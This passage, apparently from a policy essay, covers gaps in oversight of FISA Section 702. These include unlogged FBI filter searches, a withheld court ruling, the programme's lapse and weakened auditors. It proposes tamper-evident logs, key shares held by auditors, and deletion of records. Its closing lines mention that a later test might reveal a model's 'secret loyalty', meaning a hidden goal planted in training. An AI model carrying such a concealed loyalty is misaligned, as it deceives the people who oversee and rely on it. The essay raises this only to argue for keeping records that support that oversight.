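These percentages missed some searches. Analysts had a tool, the "participants filter", that picked out people who had communicated with a foreign target and opened their messages. Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre despre modul în care sunt supravegheați* reports that in February 2025 the Justice Department told the court that the tool had run searches nobody had properly counted. The FBI switched it off the next month and later restored it with changes. On March 17, 2026, the court reportedly ruled that using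 such filters to reach an American's messages is a search, and ordered the government to rebuild them.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* objects that searches nobody logs also escape audits and the annual count. Suppose the FBI logged 1,000 searches, of which 11 broke the rules, and ran another 200 through a filter without keeping the required records. It would report 98.9% compliance, but counting those 200 as violations, the true figure would be 82%. The public doesn't know how many searches went unrecorded.

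The court objected to the filters, though a weaker court might have ignored them. Yet in the same ruling it approved another year of collection, and the government appealed. By law, officials had until September 13 to publish the ruling or a summary of its legal conclusions. They had done neither by late October, when two senators accused the administration of hiding the ruling while asking Congress to renew the programme.

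Other overseers have also lost strength. The inspector general found that the FBI's audit office was short of staff and merging with another division. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the independent board that reviews how surveillance affects civil liberties, which left the board without a quorum. Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) argues that nobody can now independently verify the programme's compliance record. That is probably too strong while the court and the inspector general still operate, but both depend heavily on what the agencies record and disclose.

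The expiry date did not stop the surveillance either. Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, after Congress missed a renewal deadline for the first time in nearly two decades. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) explains that collection may continue for as long as the court's yearly approval lasts, and that a company that refuses to cooperate risks a fine of $250,000 a day. The approval runs until March 17, 2027. In November the director of national intelligence testified that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in the number of communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

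Even so, the expiry date gave critics some bargaining power. In April the House passed a renewal that included monthly reviews of every FBI search for an American and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the rules. The Senate voted in June not to take it up. Some senators now want to attach a renewal to a bill that Congress has to pass, and reform groups object that this would prevent a separate vote on requiring warrants. An expiry date would be a stronger limit if collection had to stop on that date.

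### What technology can enforce

Better technology could have closed the gap that the filters exposed. If the database could not have decrypted an American's message without first writing a log entry, opening one through a filter would have created a record, whether or not the FBI's lawyers considered it a search.

Officials could still delete entries later, so each entry should contain a digital fingerprint of the one before it, and the operators should publish the latest fingerprint every day. Altering an old entry would change every later fingerprint, so the log would no longer match the published ones. Web browsers already rely on public logs like this to detect fraudulent website certificates. A surveillance agency could publish its fingerprints immediately and the searches years later, to avoid warning suspects. But a log can't show whether a search was justified, and it is little use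 if the auditors who should read it have lost their jobs.

A legal limit lasts only as long as officials obey it and someone can punish them if they don't. Encryption depends less on the operator's goodwill. A president can ignore a rule requiring an auditor's approval and search the database anyway, but not if decrypting the data requires a share of the key that the auditor holds. He can still replace the auditor with someone who will use the share as he wishes, have the police threaten the key holders, or persuade a friendly legislature to fund a new database without this protection.

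All of this would take time and be hard to hide, so technical limits, like transparency, are most valuable before a takeover.

Only deletion can keep old records from every later government. The German occupiers of the Netherlands could look up people's religion in the population register because Dutch officials had recorded it there. A country that logs AI use could erase ordinary users' records within weeks and ministers' records after some years. It should keep companies' model-training records much longer, since a new test might reveal a model's secret loyalty years after training, and these records contain little about private citizens.
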